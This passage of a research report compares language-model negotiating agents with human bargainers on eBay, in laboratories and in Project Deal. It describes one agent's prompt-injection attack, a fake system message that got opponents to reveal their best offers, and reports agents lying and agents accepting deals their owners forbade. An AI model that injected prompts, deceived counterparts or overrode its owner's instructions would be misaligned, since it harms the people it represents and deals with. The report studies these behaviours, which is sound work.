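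Liang and Xu attribute part of the delay to sellers' opening offers. Sellers that go first propose 60.5 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither kind of buyer. These offers can't explain all of the delay, because negotiations take almost exactly as many offers (2.97) when buyers go first. Those buyers ask for 77.8 units on average when demand is high and 41.6 when it is low, so the seller could infer the demand and settle. The agents probably spend most of the extra turns haggling over the payment.

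### Contracts that lose money

In the bottom tier, 19.2% of deals were loss-making, and two models agreed to almost all of them. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the tier's third model. Gemini-2.5-Flash and all six models in the higher tiers are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B aren't reasoning models, but they are also the oldest of the nine, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

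Most of these mistakes look like bad arithmetic. Buyers accepted a loss in 5.1% of deals and sellers in 1.4%, although the buyers knew more. The buyer's calculation is harder because it has to estimate how many units it will sell, while a seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs. Whatever the cause, the agent accepted a contract that its owner had told it to refuse. Liang and Xu recommend that a separate program check the profit before a weaker model can accept an offer. The check is simple if offers are structured, and each owner can run its own without a mediator.

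### Who gets the larger share

Going first made little difference. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't. Under Rubinstein's formula, which doesn't account for the private information or the deadline, opening would be worth 5 to 9 percentage points at these discount factors. When both factors are 0.9, the limit of ten offers should reverse the advantage, because the agent that goes second would make the last offer. Neither effect seems to have had much influence on how the models bargained.

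Rubinstein's theory predicts a larger share for the more patient agent. The language models' agreements followed this pattern but were closer to an even split. With a discount factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the theory gives buyers about 13% of the surplus, but they got 40%. With the factors reversed, it gives them 91%, and they got 71%. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the division to patience, but the four factors in their calculation explain only about 15% of all the variation and don't include the model's provider.

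The provider also made a large difference. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The buyer's share was highest with Qwen3-Max, at 91%, but Qwen3-Max was also the seller that accepted the remaining 9%, so the result doesn't show that it negotiates well. Its weakness as a seller became clear when the top models from the three companies bargained with each other. All 1,440 of those negotiations ended in a deal.

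| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | about 60% | 27.3% |

Gemini-3-Pro typically claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus in its first offer. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its costs and then respond passively. Liang and Xu don't know what in the models' training produced these habits.

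An owner can also give its agent a discount factor that overstates or understates the owner's patience. Liang and Xu tested this by keeping the opponent's factor at 0.9 and giving the agent a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. If the owner's true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, when the prompt gave the true factor. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the prompt gave a lower one. If the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine earned more as sellers when the prompt gave 0.9.

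This would be harder to exploit in a real negotiation. Both agents' prompts contained the same false figure, but in a real negotiation the other agent would have to believe a claim about patience that is easy to make falsely.

### When both limits are private

Liang and Xu's seller knew everything except demand. The agents in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment were more like the laptop's buyer and seller, because neither knew the other's limit or whether a deal was possible. Five models bargained over 600 consumer goods. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, which made 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds. For 400 of the goods, the buyer's limit was above the seller's. The table covers only these goods, and its shares are calculated only from negotiations that ended in a deal.

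| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

Sellers usually got more than buyers. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the seller's listing price, which comes before the buyer's first turn and may anchor the talks. The way they set the limits may also have helped sellers. Each seller's limit was between 10% and 40% below the item's lowest past price, which both agents could look up. Any price within the historical range therefore gave the seller a gain, but did not always give the buyer one.

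OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its limit, compared with about twice for the others. It then gave up 55% of the remaining distance to its limit in each round, the fastest rate of any seller. With a limit of 60 for the laptop, it would ask about 182, then 115, then 85. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave up 43% per round as a seller. Starting from 120, it would ask 94 and then 80. These prices are calculated from averages rather than taken from real negotiations, but they show that o3 could make larger concessions and still ask more than Gemini because it had started so high.

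Conceding quickly did not help buyers. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave up 67% of the remaining distance per round, more than any other buyer, and got both the smallest share and the fewest deals. It did worst on cheap items, where it had little room for error. Its share was 17% in the fifth of cases with the lowest buyer limits and 30% in the fifth with the highest, while o3's stayed between 44% and 50%. Five models are too few to show which behaviors produced these results, since a model that opens high, for example, may also be better at judging when to stop.

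In the other 200 cases no price suited both sides, so the right outcome was no deal, and the models nearly always reached it. Buyers accepted a loss in at most 0.4% of these negotiations, and sellers in between 0% (o3) and 2.3% (GPT-4.1). But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash 9.5%, so an agent that avoids losses against most opponents may still accept them against a persistent one.

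The low rates are also partly due to the prompts, which required agents to calculate their gain before acting and included advice on when to leave. The figures don't measure how quickly the agents recognised a hopeless negotiation, because running out of rounds and quitting both count as correct results.

### Training an agent to hold out, then to close

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. In reinforcement learning, they bargained with GPT-4.1 and learned from the rewards they received.

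Imitation made the models tougher. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share as a seller rose from 32.5% to 60.6%, while the proportion of its negotiations ending in a deal fell by about 10 percentage points. The larger model became too tough. As a seller, it closed 49.3% of possible deals, down from 97.3% before training. Even with 68% of the surplus in those deals, the most that imitation achieved for sellers in any price range, it would have captured only about a third of the total surplus, compared with about 38% before training.

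Reinforcement learning then undid almost all of this. The larger model again closed 99.0% of its deals as a seller, but its share fell to 40.2%, almost exactly where it had started.

The reward explains why. An agent that made a deal scored up to 1 point for its share of the surplus, but it scored 0 on this part if it walked away or accepted a loss. Walking away from a bad deal therefore scored no better than accepting it, and holding out put a positive reward at risk. When no profitable deal existed, the smaller model sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss 4.0% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, an opponent it hadn't trained with, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest a penalty for accepting a loss, which seems an obvious improvement, but they haven't tested it.

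### One model, hundreds of prompts

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) kept the model the same and varied the instructions. In a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents conducted 180,098 negotiations, some over the price of a used table or chair and others over several terms of a job or a rental contract.

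The researchers had another model rate each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, but in the job and rental talks they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal but more often ended talks without one. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from an agent prompted to win by ruthless tactics.

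People chose their own prompts, so the warm prompts may also have contained other good ideas. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

One agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection against its opponents by sending a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible." Many agents complied, and Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value. Prompt injection defeats the main privacy advantage of bargaining without a mediator, since the opponent learns what the agent would have hesitated to tell a neutral party.

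Separate commands don't prevent this attack as long as agents can also send text. A designer could remove the text, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that this would only slightly reduce the number of deals and the surplus realised. When their agents could exchange only numbers, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the surplus realised fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. But removing the text can also change how the buyer and seller divide the gains. In GPT-5-mini's negotiations with itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

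### Language models against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against students at the end of a business-school negotiation course. The two sides exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds, then accepted or rejected a structured contract. In a negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students got 53.8%, a lead that could be due to chance. The students had been coached on this type of negotiation immediately beforehand.

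Some of GPT-5's lead in the property result may come from its role, because it was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers. Both results also exclude the roughly 8% of negotiations that failed.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how well two sides could find joint gains in another job negotiation. Pairs of students averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale, while GPT-5 bargaining with itself scored 0.960. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800 and Gemini-2.5-Flash 0.754, both clearly below the students. Software that helped the agents track the other side's interests and plan ahead raised these two scores to 0.903 and 0.860, but made almost no difference to GPT-5. Some models can therefore find most of the joint gains without a mediator in a problem of this size, though the Wi-Fi assignment and Klein's 100-clause contracts were vastly larger.

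The agents often lied, at rates of about 11% for Grok-4 and 40% for Gemini-3-Pro in talks between models. Lying was more common when price was the only issue, perhaps because claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in negotiations over several issues to 50% in those over price alone.

*PieArena* can't show how often language models in general fail to walk away, because the researchers dropped models that failed a test of this before the main experiment. One of the 13 remaining models, ERNIE-4.5, still respected its outside option only 95.0% of the time.

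### A message format for agent standards

Albayaydh and Zhao designed their test for the Agent2Agent standard, which doesn't define offers or acceptances. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other values A at 1 and B at 2. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their total gain is 400, the maximum. If they split both goods evenly, it is 300, or 75% of the maximum.

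They tested two of Meta's Llama models under three conditions, with 30 negotiations each.

| Condition | Deals, smaller model | Efficiency of its deals | Deals, larger model | Efficiency of its deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after checking) | 75% | 93% | 76% |
| Structured messages | 100% | 76% | 100% | 84% |
| Structured messages, checked by a host | 100% | 78% | 100% | 83% |

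Structured messages made it certain whether the agents had a deal, but the smaller model's deals were still barely better than an even split. Requiring an agent to state its offer clearly doesn't make it notice that a different offer would be better for both. The host's checks made the smaller model's results more consistent but hardly changed the larger model's.

Two of the proposed rules would also cause trouble, because a host that enforced them would influence the terms of the deal and not just the order of the messages. Each offer states the share of each good that the sender wants, and the first rule, read literally, forbids the two agents' latest demands for a good from adding up to more than the whole. If the seller of a service demands 70%, the buyer could then demand at most 30%, which rules out ordinary haggling. The second rule requires an agent to give a reason if it makes its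 own terms worse twice in a row, as anyone who concedes steadily does.

The test is also simpler than real exchanges between companies' agents. In the published code, two agents take turns in a loop that ends only when one accepts an offer or after eight rounds. The message format includes an exit option, but the loop doesn't check for it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments follow the alternating-offers protocol to different degrees.

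| Study | Turns | Exit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Alternating offers with text | No | Ten single offers |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Alternating turns after the seller's listing price | Yes | Ten rounds |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Messages in turn | Yes | Unclear |
| Zhu and colleagues | Messages in turn, then a structured contract | Yes | Six rounds |
| Albayaydh and Zhao | Alternating offers | In the message format only | Eight rounds |

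Liang and Xu's agents agreed 98.9% of the time, while those in the MIT competition agreed in 63% to 75% of negotiations, depending on the scenario. The rules and prompts probably explain the gap. In Liang and Xu's experiment, a deal was always possible, neither agent could leave, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The competition's agents had alternatives to a deal, and many were prompted to be tough. The model doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4o-mini, which ran every agent in the competition, also agreed often in Liang and Xu's experiment. It was one of their three bottom-tier models, which reached a deal 96.8% of the time on average, so it must have done so at least 90% of the time.

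Opening with a high price seems to be much less risky than refusing to move from it, which helps reconcile the two studies of toughness. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 demanded the most and still closed the most deals, while dominant agents in the MIT competition closed fewer. But o3 conceded a lot after opening high. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which conceded slowly as a seller, had the lowest deal rate of the five models in that role.

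The stronger model got the larger share when both models came from the same company, but it is harder to say whether this holds in general. The table shows the buyer's share when Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

An agent does better with GPT-5.2 whichever model it bargains against, especially as a seller. More capable agents also got better prices in Project Deal, an Anthropic trial with real goods. Liang and Xu argue that this pattern doesn't hold when comparing models from different companies, because Qwen3-Max sold so badly despite its high general ability. That is good evidence that general ability doesn't guarantee good bargaining. But all three models compared were their companies' best, so the result doesn't show that a clearly weaker model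 can beat a stronger one.

*LLM Rationalis?* compares people with four language models and concludes that better models don't negotiate better. It reports that the models made extreme demands regardless of their bargaining power. The larger comparisons don't support this conclusion as a general rule. Liang and Xu's top-tier models realised more of the surplus than the bottom tier and made no loss-making deals with copies of themselves, and GPT-5 led *PieArena*'s rankings of models. The disagreement may partly be about what "better" means. Avoiding losses and finding joint gains depend on calculation, which newer models do much more reliably. In *PieArena*, GPT-4.1's calculations were accurate 5.4% of the time and GPT-5.2's 100%. Each side's share of the surplus also depends on its opponent, so it needn't increase when both sides use a better model.

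By late 2026, newer models had replaced all of these as the strongest available. Bergemann and colleagues' five models and GPT-5 date from 2025, and GPT-4o-mini was already a small, cheap model when it came out in 2024. Liang and Xu expect broad patterns such as high agreement, unnecessary delay and differences between providers to last, but say the exact shares and rankings need measuring again with each new release. The finding on loss-making deals is the most likely to be out of date, because the better models of the time made almost none. A company choosing an agent should still test it against the models its trading partners use, because Qwen3-Max's results against itself did not predict how badly it would sell to others.

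## Evidence from human bargainers and real markets

Language models in experiments mostly bargain over imaginary goods, but people have bargained for cash in laboratories for decades, and for real goods on websites that record every offer. How people bargain also matters to designers of software agents because most agents in real markets still bargain with people.

### Students dividing $30

Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth published one of the largest early laboratory tests of alternating offers in 1989. Two players divided 100 chips, each worth 30 cents at the start. After a refusal, the other player made the next offer and the chips lost value. A chip fell to 12 cents for a player with a discount factor of 0.4 and to 18 cents for a player with a factor of 0.6. Some games allowed two offers and others three, and if a player refused the last offer, both got nothing. Each student played ten games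 with different partners and received the winnings from one game drawn at random.

Working back from the last offer gives the amount that the opening player should offer, ignoring the odd chip.

| Offers allowed | Opener's δ | Responder's δ | Predicted opening offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.4 | $12.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.6 | $18.00 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $7.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | $4.80 |
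| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | $7.20 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | $10.80 |

The students' offers generally stayed closer to an even split of $15 than these figures were, and the offers still did not match the figures after ten games of practice.

Responders turned down 16% of opening offers, and 81% of their counteroffers would have given them less money than the offer they had just refused. For example, a responder with a discount factor of 0.4 might refuse $10 and then ask for 70 chips, which by that point are worth only $8.40. No player who wants only money and thinks one step ahead would refuse an offer and then ask for less.

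Ochs and Roth suggested that players also care about how their share compares with the other side's. Accepting $10 leaves the opener with $20. Asking for 70 chips gives the responder less money but more than half of what remains. On this view, people who refuse give up money to avoid an insulting deal, and an opener who expects refusals is wise to offer more than the theory predicts.

Inexperience also explains some of the gap. In 1985 Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton had pairs divide £1, which shrank to 25p if the first offer was refused. The opener should therefore have offered about 25p, but the most common opening offer was an even split. When the former responders took the opener's role in a second game, the most common offer was close to 25p. However, the instructions had told players they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximizing their winnings, which may have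 discouraged generosity.

In 2002, an experiment by Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues used software opponents to test whether people offer more than the equilibrium amount out of concern for the other player or because they don't look ahead. The players could make up to three offers to divide $5, and the sum halved after each refusal, so the equilibrium opening offer was $1.25. People offered other people $2.11 on average. They offered $1.84 to programs that they knew would play the equilibrium strategy, and $1.22 to those programs after a short lesson in reasoning backward. Concern for the other player therefore accounts for less than a third of the gap, and most of the rest comes from not looking ahead. A software agent can look ahead easily, but a person may still refuse its equilibrium offer.

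These games represent delay by shrinking the money, and nobody actually waits. *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments* reports that earlier research on such games found no sensitivity to discount factors or to the number of periods. It compares the shrinking sum with two more realistic procedures, one that pays the players later and one that makes them wait during the bargaining. In experiments where each refusal postponed payment by a week or a month, the more patient side had an advantage, though this advantage depended on some money being available at once. The weak effect of patience in the older experiments may therefore be due more to the procedure than to how people bargain.

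### Outside options in the laboratory

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton had more success with the outside-option principle, under which an option affects the outcome only if it is worth more than what an agent would get by bargaining. In an experiment published in 1989, two players divided £7, which lost 10% of its value after each refusal. After refusing an offer, the responder could leave and take a fixed sum.

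| Responder's outside option | Responder's share under the principle | Responder's share if the players split the difference | What most deals were close to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £3.32 | £3.50 | An even split |
| £2 | £3.32 | £4.50 | An even split |
| £4 | £4.00 | £5.50 | £4 |

An option of £2 made little difference, as the principle predicts. A taste for fairness may have contributed to this result, because an even split is both the obvious fair deal and very nearly the predicted one. The games with the £4 option are the better test, because a taste for equality would have lowered the responder's share to £3.50.

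*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) tested a theory in which ordinary bargainers imitate stubborn ones who never lower their demands. In the theory, outside options make this imitation pointless, so the players agree immediately. In the laboratory, outside options reduced imitation and delay only when the players shared an idea of what counted as stubborn. Players also left for their outside options too often.

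### Twenty-five million negotiations on eBay

The largest body of evidence comes from Best Offer, an eBay feature that lets buyers haggle over a listed price. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) studied more than 25 million of these exchanges in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*. Most of the detail is in their 2018 working paper, which covers listings from June 2012 to May 2013 with prices up to $1,000.

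The rules are close to the alternating-offers protocol. The seller posts a price as an opening offer to everyone. A buyer may then make an offer, which the seller accepts, declines or counters. At the time, each side could make three offers, not counting the listed price, and each offer expired after 48 hours. eBay raised the limit to five in 2017, though only about 1.1% of exchanges had reached the old limit. After a seller declines, the buyer may offer again or pay the listed price, whereas an exit in the state machine ends the talks.

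On average, buyers opened at 61% of the listed price, and exchanges lasted 1.66 offers. About 45% of exchanges ended in a deal, at an average of 73% of the listed price. For each stage, the table includes only exchanges in which the seller had not already declined.

| Who responds, and to what | Accepts | Makes a counteroffer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, to the buyer's first offer | 33% | 27% | 40% |
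| Buyer, to the seller's first counteroffer | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| Seller, to the buyer's second offer | 32% | 45% | 23% |
| Buyer, to the seller's second counteroffer | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Seller, to the buyer's third offer | 31% | 49% | 20% |
| Buyer, to the seller's final counteroffer | 31% | Not allowed | 69% |

In nearly three quarters of all deals, the seller accepted the first offer. (NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (2020), which summarizes the same research, puts immediate agreement at 17% of exchanges, but both versions of the study put it at one third.) Rubinstein's model predicts immediate agreement, but this is weak evidence that eBay's users know each other's limits, because a seller who is keen to sell would also accept a decent first offer from a buyer whose limit they didn't know.

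The last column combines refusals with offers that went unanswered. The researchers' diagram has branches for accepting, declining and making a counteroffer, but none for an offer that expired without an answer. About 55% of exchanges ended without a deal, but these figures don't show how many ended because someone refused and how many because someone stopped replying. The difference matters to a designer because an agent can act on a refusal at once but might wait 48 hours for a reply that never comes.

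Some buyers were never willing to pay what the seller needed, so failure isn't necessarily a mistake. Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimated the two sides' private values from the same kind of data. For the median product, talks failed 43% of the time when the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. That is close to the share of worthwhile deals lost under the best possible rule in the textbook case with evenly spread limits, which is about 44%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the deals lost under that rule are the least valuable ones, while eBay's users may lose better ones.

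### Patience, experience and the habit of splitting

Backus and colleagues counted buyers as patient if they chose the slowest and cheapest shipping after bargaining. For used goods, patient buyers paid less by about 7 percentage points of the average price for the same product sold without bargaining. The difference was still nearly 6 points after adjusting for experience. For new goods, patience had no clear effect.

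The direction agrees with theory, but slow shipping is an imperfect measure of patience. Someone who picks it may just be careful with money, and such a person presumably haggles harder too.

Experience also helped buyers. For used goods, a buyer with ten times as many earlier negotiations paid about 4 points less. (This figure is converted from the researchers' estimate, which is on a logarithmic scale. Their text treats the estimate as the effect of a 1% increase in experience, which overstates the effect about a hundredfold.) Sellers with ten times as much experience got prices about 3 points higher for used goods and 5 points higher for new ones, but the advantage for used goods disappeared after adjustment for the buyer's patience.

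Theory explains less well why sellers came down and buyers went up gradually, each responding to the other's concessions. In exchanges that ended with the seller accepting the buyer's second offer, the listed price was typically about $120 and the first offer about $75. The seller then came down by about $13 and the buyer went up by $12. In exchanges that reached the same point and failed, the seller had come down by less than $6, even though the average listed price was about $200.

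eBay's users also like to split the difference. About 7% of offers fell exactly halfway between the two most recent prices, and the other side was 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to accept such an offer than its size alone would suggest. If a seller asks 100 and the buyer offers 60, a counteroffer of 80 can do better than one of 79, although 79 is cheaper for the buyer. Halfway between two offers isn't halfway between two limits, so an agent can exploit this habit by opening at an extreme price.

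Backus and colleagues found signs that each offer takes the same time and trouble whatever the item's price. Buyers of cheap items more often paid the listed price without haggling, and sellers of these items who got an offer tended to accept it immediately. Software could remove most of this effort, and haggling might then spread to goods that people don't bother to bargain over now.

The speed of a reply also affects the outcome. Fong's *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* reports that the longer an eBay seller took to reply, the more likely the talks were to fail, while the longer a buyer took, the more likely the seller was to accept the buyer's offer. These effects appeared even for delays under six hours. They fit the theory that waiting signals a strong position, but the signal might lose its meaning once programs can wait without any disadvantage.

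In May 2016, eBay Germany began letting desktop users, but not mobile users, attach a message to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, compared the two groups and found that messages reduced the rate of failed negotiations by 14% among people who sent one because the option had become available. The benefit took time to appear, which they attribute to repeat users learning what to write.

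### Agents trained on eBay's records

Etan Green and Barry Plunkett (2022) used eBay data to train neural networks to bargain under the Best Offer rules. They modeled bargaining as a Markov decision process, in which an agent picks the move with the best long-run result against an environment that responds with fixed probabilities. Here the environment was how people had responded in the past. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the buyer agents came close to the best achievable result and outperformed people by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer.

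Human buyers seem to have left room for improvement by giving up too soon. More than half gave up at the seller's first counteroffer, although sellers who got a second offer accepted it 32% of the time and made another counteroffer 45% of the time. A low opening offer is also fairly safe on eBay, because if the seller declines, the buyer can try again or pay the listed price. The main risk is that somebody else buys the item first.

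The result applies to one buyer using such an agent among ordinary people. If half of all buyers used one, sellers would see many more low offers and would probably raise their listed prices or concede less. The agent's records of past behaviour would then no longer match how sellers act. The training also can't show what happens when the seller is a program too.

eBay's sellers do already have a very simple one. A seller can set a secret price above which eBay accepts an offer automatically and another below which eBay declines it. This rule never makes a counteroffer, but it does mean that the host knows something about the seller's limit.

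### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment with its own staff in which agents represented both sides. The only detailed source on it is the company's own account, *Project Deal* (2026). The 69 volunteers worked in the San Francisco office, and each had a budget of $100. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. Each person's answers became the instructions for their agent.

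The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The system called on them in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer on someone else's, or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language with no fixed protocol. Once the market opened, the owners could not intervene and did not approve the deals.

In one exchange, a buyer's agent wanted a bicycle, and a seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and latch and proposed $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and they agreed.

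The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from over 500 listed items. Participants rated the fairness of deals at around 4, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Some results show how little information the agents had. One employee ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned, and an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog invented a story about moving house.

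Anthropic also ran three copies of the market whose deals it did not carry out. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because the same people offered the same goods in every market, the company could compare the two models directly.

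| Outcome | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher, which could be chance |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 more |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 less |

The median price was $12, so these are large differences. The folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and for $38 with Haiku. Yet people hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

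The random assignment makes this better evidence than most comparisons of negotiating agents. Its main limitation is that the real market used only Opus, so all the evidence for the stronger model's advantage comes from deals that nobody carried out. Anthropic adds that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling. Both models also came from one company, and Liang and Xu point out that in controlled trials across companies, a more capable model did not always get the larger share.

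Telling an agent to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews.

Anthropic got a slightly different result in September 2026, when employees' agents traded books based on ranked wish lists. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the experiment, drawing on reporting by the *Financial Times*. Agents told to be tough and merciless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their owners' lists so that every agent could get a book. Their owners may have approved, but most people would not expect an agent representing them to give up part of their gain for a stranger's benefit.

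### Suppliers, second-hand sellers and car buyers

Commercial use is most advanced in purchasing, but the published evidence is limited. The best-known case is Walmart, which uses software from Pactum to negotiate with smaller suppliers that its buyers have no time for. Liang and Xu write that the system covers thousands of suppliers, citing Pactum's own website. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Maersk and Vodafone also run AI negotiators at scale and that the contracts are binding, but it gives no results.

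Remko Van Hoek and colleagues, two of whom worked at Walmart, reported figures in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. In a pilot with 89 suppliers in Canada, a chatbot reached agreement with 64%, in 11 days on average, and saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. These results were measured, but they come from the buyer and don't show what a human negotiator would have achieved with the same suppliers, or whether the suppliers gained anything in return for the lower prices. The pilot also predates current language models.

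FishBargain is a similar agent that haggles for private sellers of second-hand goods on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. It has separate parts for extracting prices from the conversation, planning the next move and writing the reply. Bergemann and colleagues mention a test with real sellers but do not say whether the agent affected prices or sales. Liang and Xu describe Alibaba's Accio as equipping agents to negotiate with suppliers, but its results are also unclear.

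CarEdge, a US company, offers automated negotiation to car buyers. Kern (2026) interviewed its chief executive, Zach Shefska, in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* about whether businesses should be free to refuse to deal with a customer's agent. Shefska has an obvious interest in the answer, but refusal is a real problem for any agent in an open market, since a dealer controls which prices to disclose and through which channels, and can decline to negotiate at all.

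### Who hosted the talks and enforced the deals

| Case | Host | Software on both sides? | Free to leave? | Who completes or enforces the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory games | Experimenters | Rarely on even one side | Only where the rules say so | Experimenters pay the players |
| eBay Best Offer | eBay | No, apart from sellers' automatic rules | Yes | eBay's payment and dispute procedures |
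| Green and Plunkett's agents | A simulation of eBay | An agent against simulated people | Yes | Nobody; the deals are hypothetical |
| Project Deal | Anthropic, on Slack | Yes | Yes, by not replying | Anthropic settles the money; staff swap goods in person |
| Anthropic's book trades | Anthropic | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Walmart and Pactum | Pactum, on Walmart's behalf | No | Yes | The two companies, under contract law |
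| FishBargain | Xianyu | No, in ordinary use | Yes | Xianyu's payment system, which holds the money until delivery |
| CarEdge | The dealer's usual channels | Usually not | Yes, for both | Buyer and dealer, under contract law |

No neutral third party worked out the terms in any of these cases. People and programs can clearly find prices by themselves, at least when they are bargaining over one item and one price. But every real deal in the table had a platform, an employer or a court behind it to enforce it, and the people in the eBay data could rely on a large company if the parcel never arrived. The eBay figures therefore support the idea that one trusted platform can serve every pair of strangers at least as well as they support doing without a third party.

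The host isn't always neutral either. A supplier that negotiates with Walmart uses software that Walmart has chosen and paid for, so Walmart's contractor decides what counts as an offer and when the talks are over.

Evidence of bargaining between two software agents over real goods is much scarcer. It consists of the 186 deals in Project Deal and the book trades, all between colleagues at one company, whose own models acted for everybody. If an agent had agreed to something absurd, its owner could have resolved it with the other colleague in person. None of these cases involved two agents that came from different designers, met on an open network without a common host, and closed a deal that cost real money to break. For a decade, researchers have justified avoiding mediators with the example of a trade fair where agents run on visitors' phones, but that example is still hypothetical.

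### Rules for acting on an owner's behalf

Anthropic began asking law firms in 2026 how an agent should negotiate for a person, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 凤凰网. Two people familiar with the company's thinking told the newspaper that it wants to learn how lawyers serve a client while keeping the outcome fair. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the same report, describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. Anthropic declined to comment.

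One person familiar with the work said that Anthropic is studying norms for talks between models. The company is also weighing how often an agent should check with its owner and how suspicious it should be of its counterpart. An agent needs some suspicion to guard against prompt injection, but too much could make it walk away from good deals. According to another person close to the company, Anthropic has also explored a signed document in which the owner confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The document resembles the mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol, but covers how the agent behaves as well as what it may spend.

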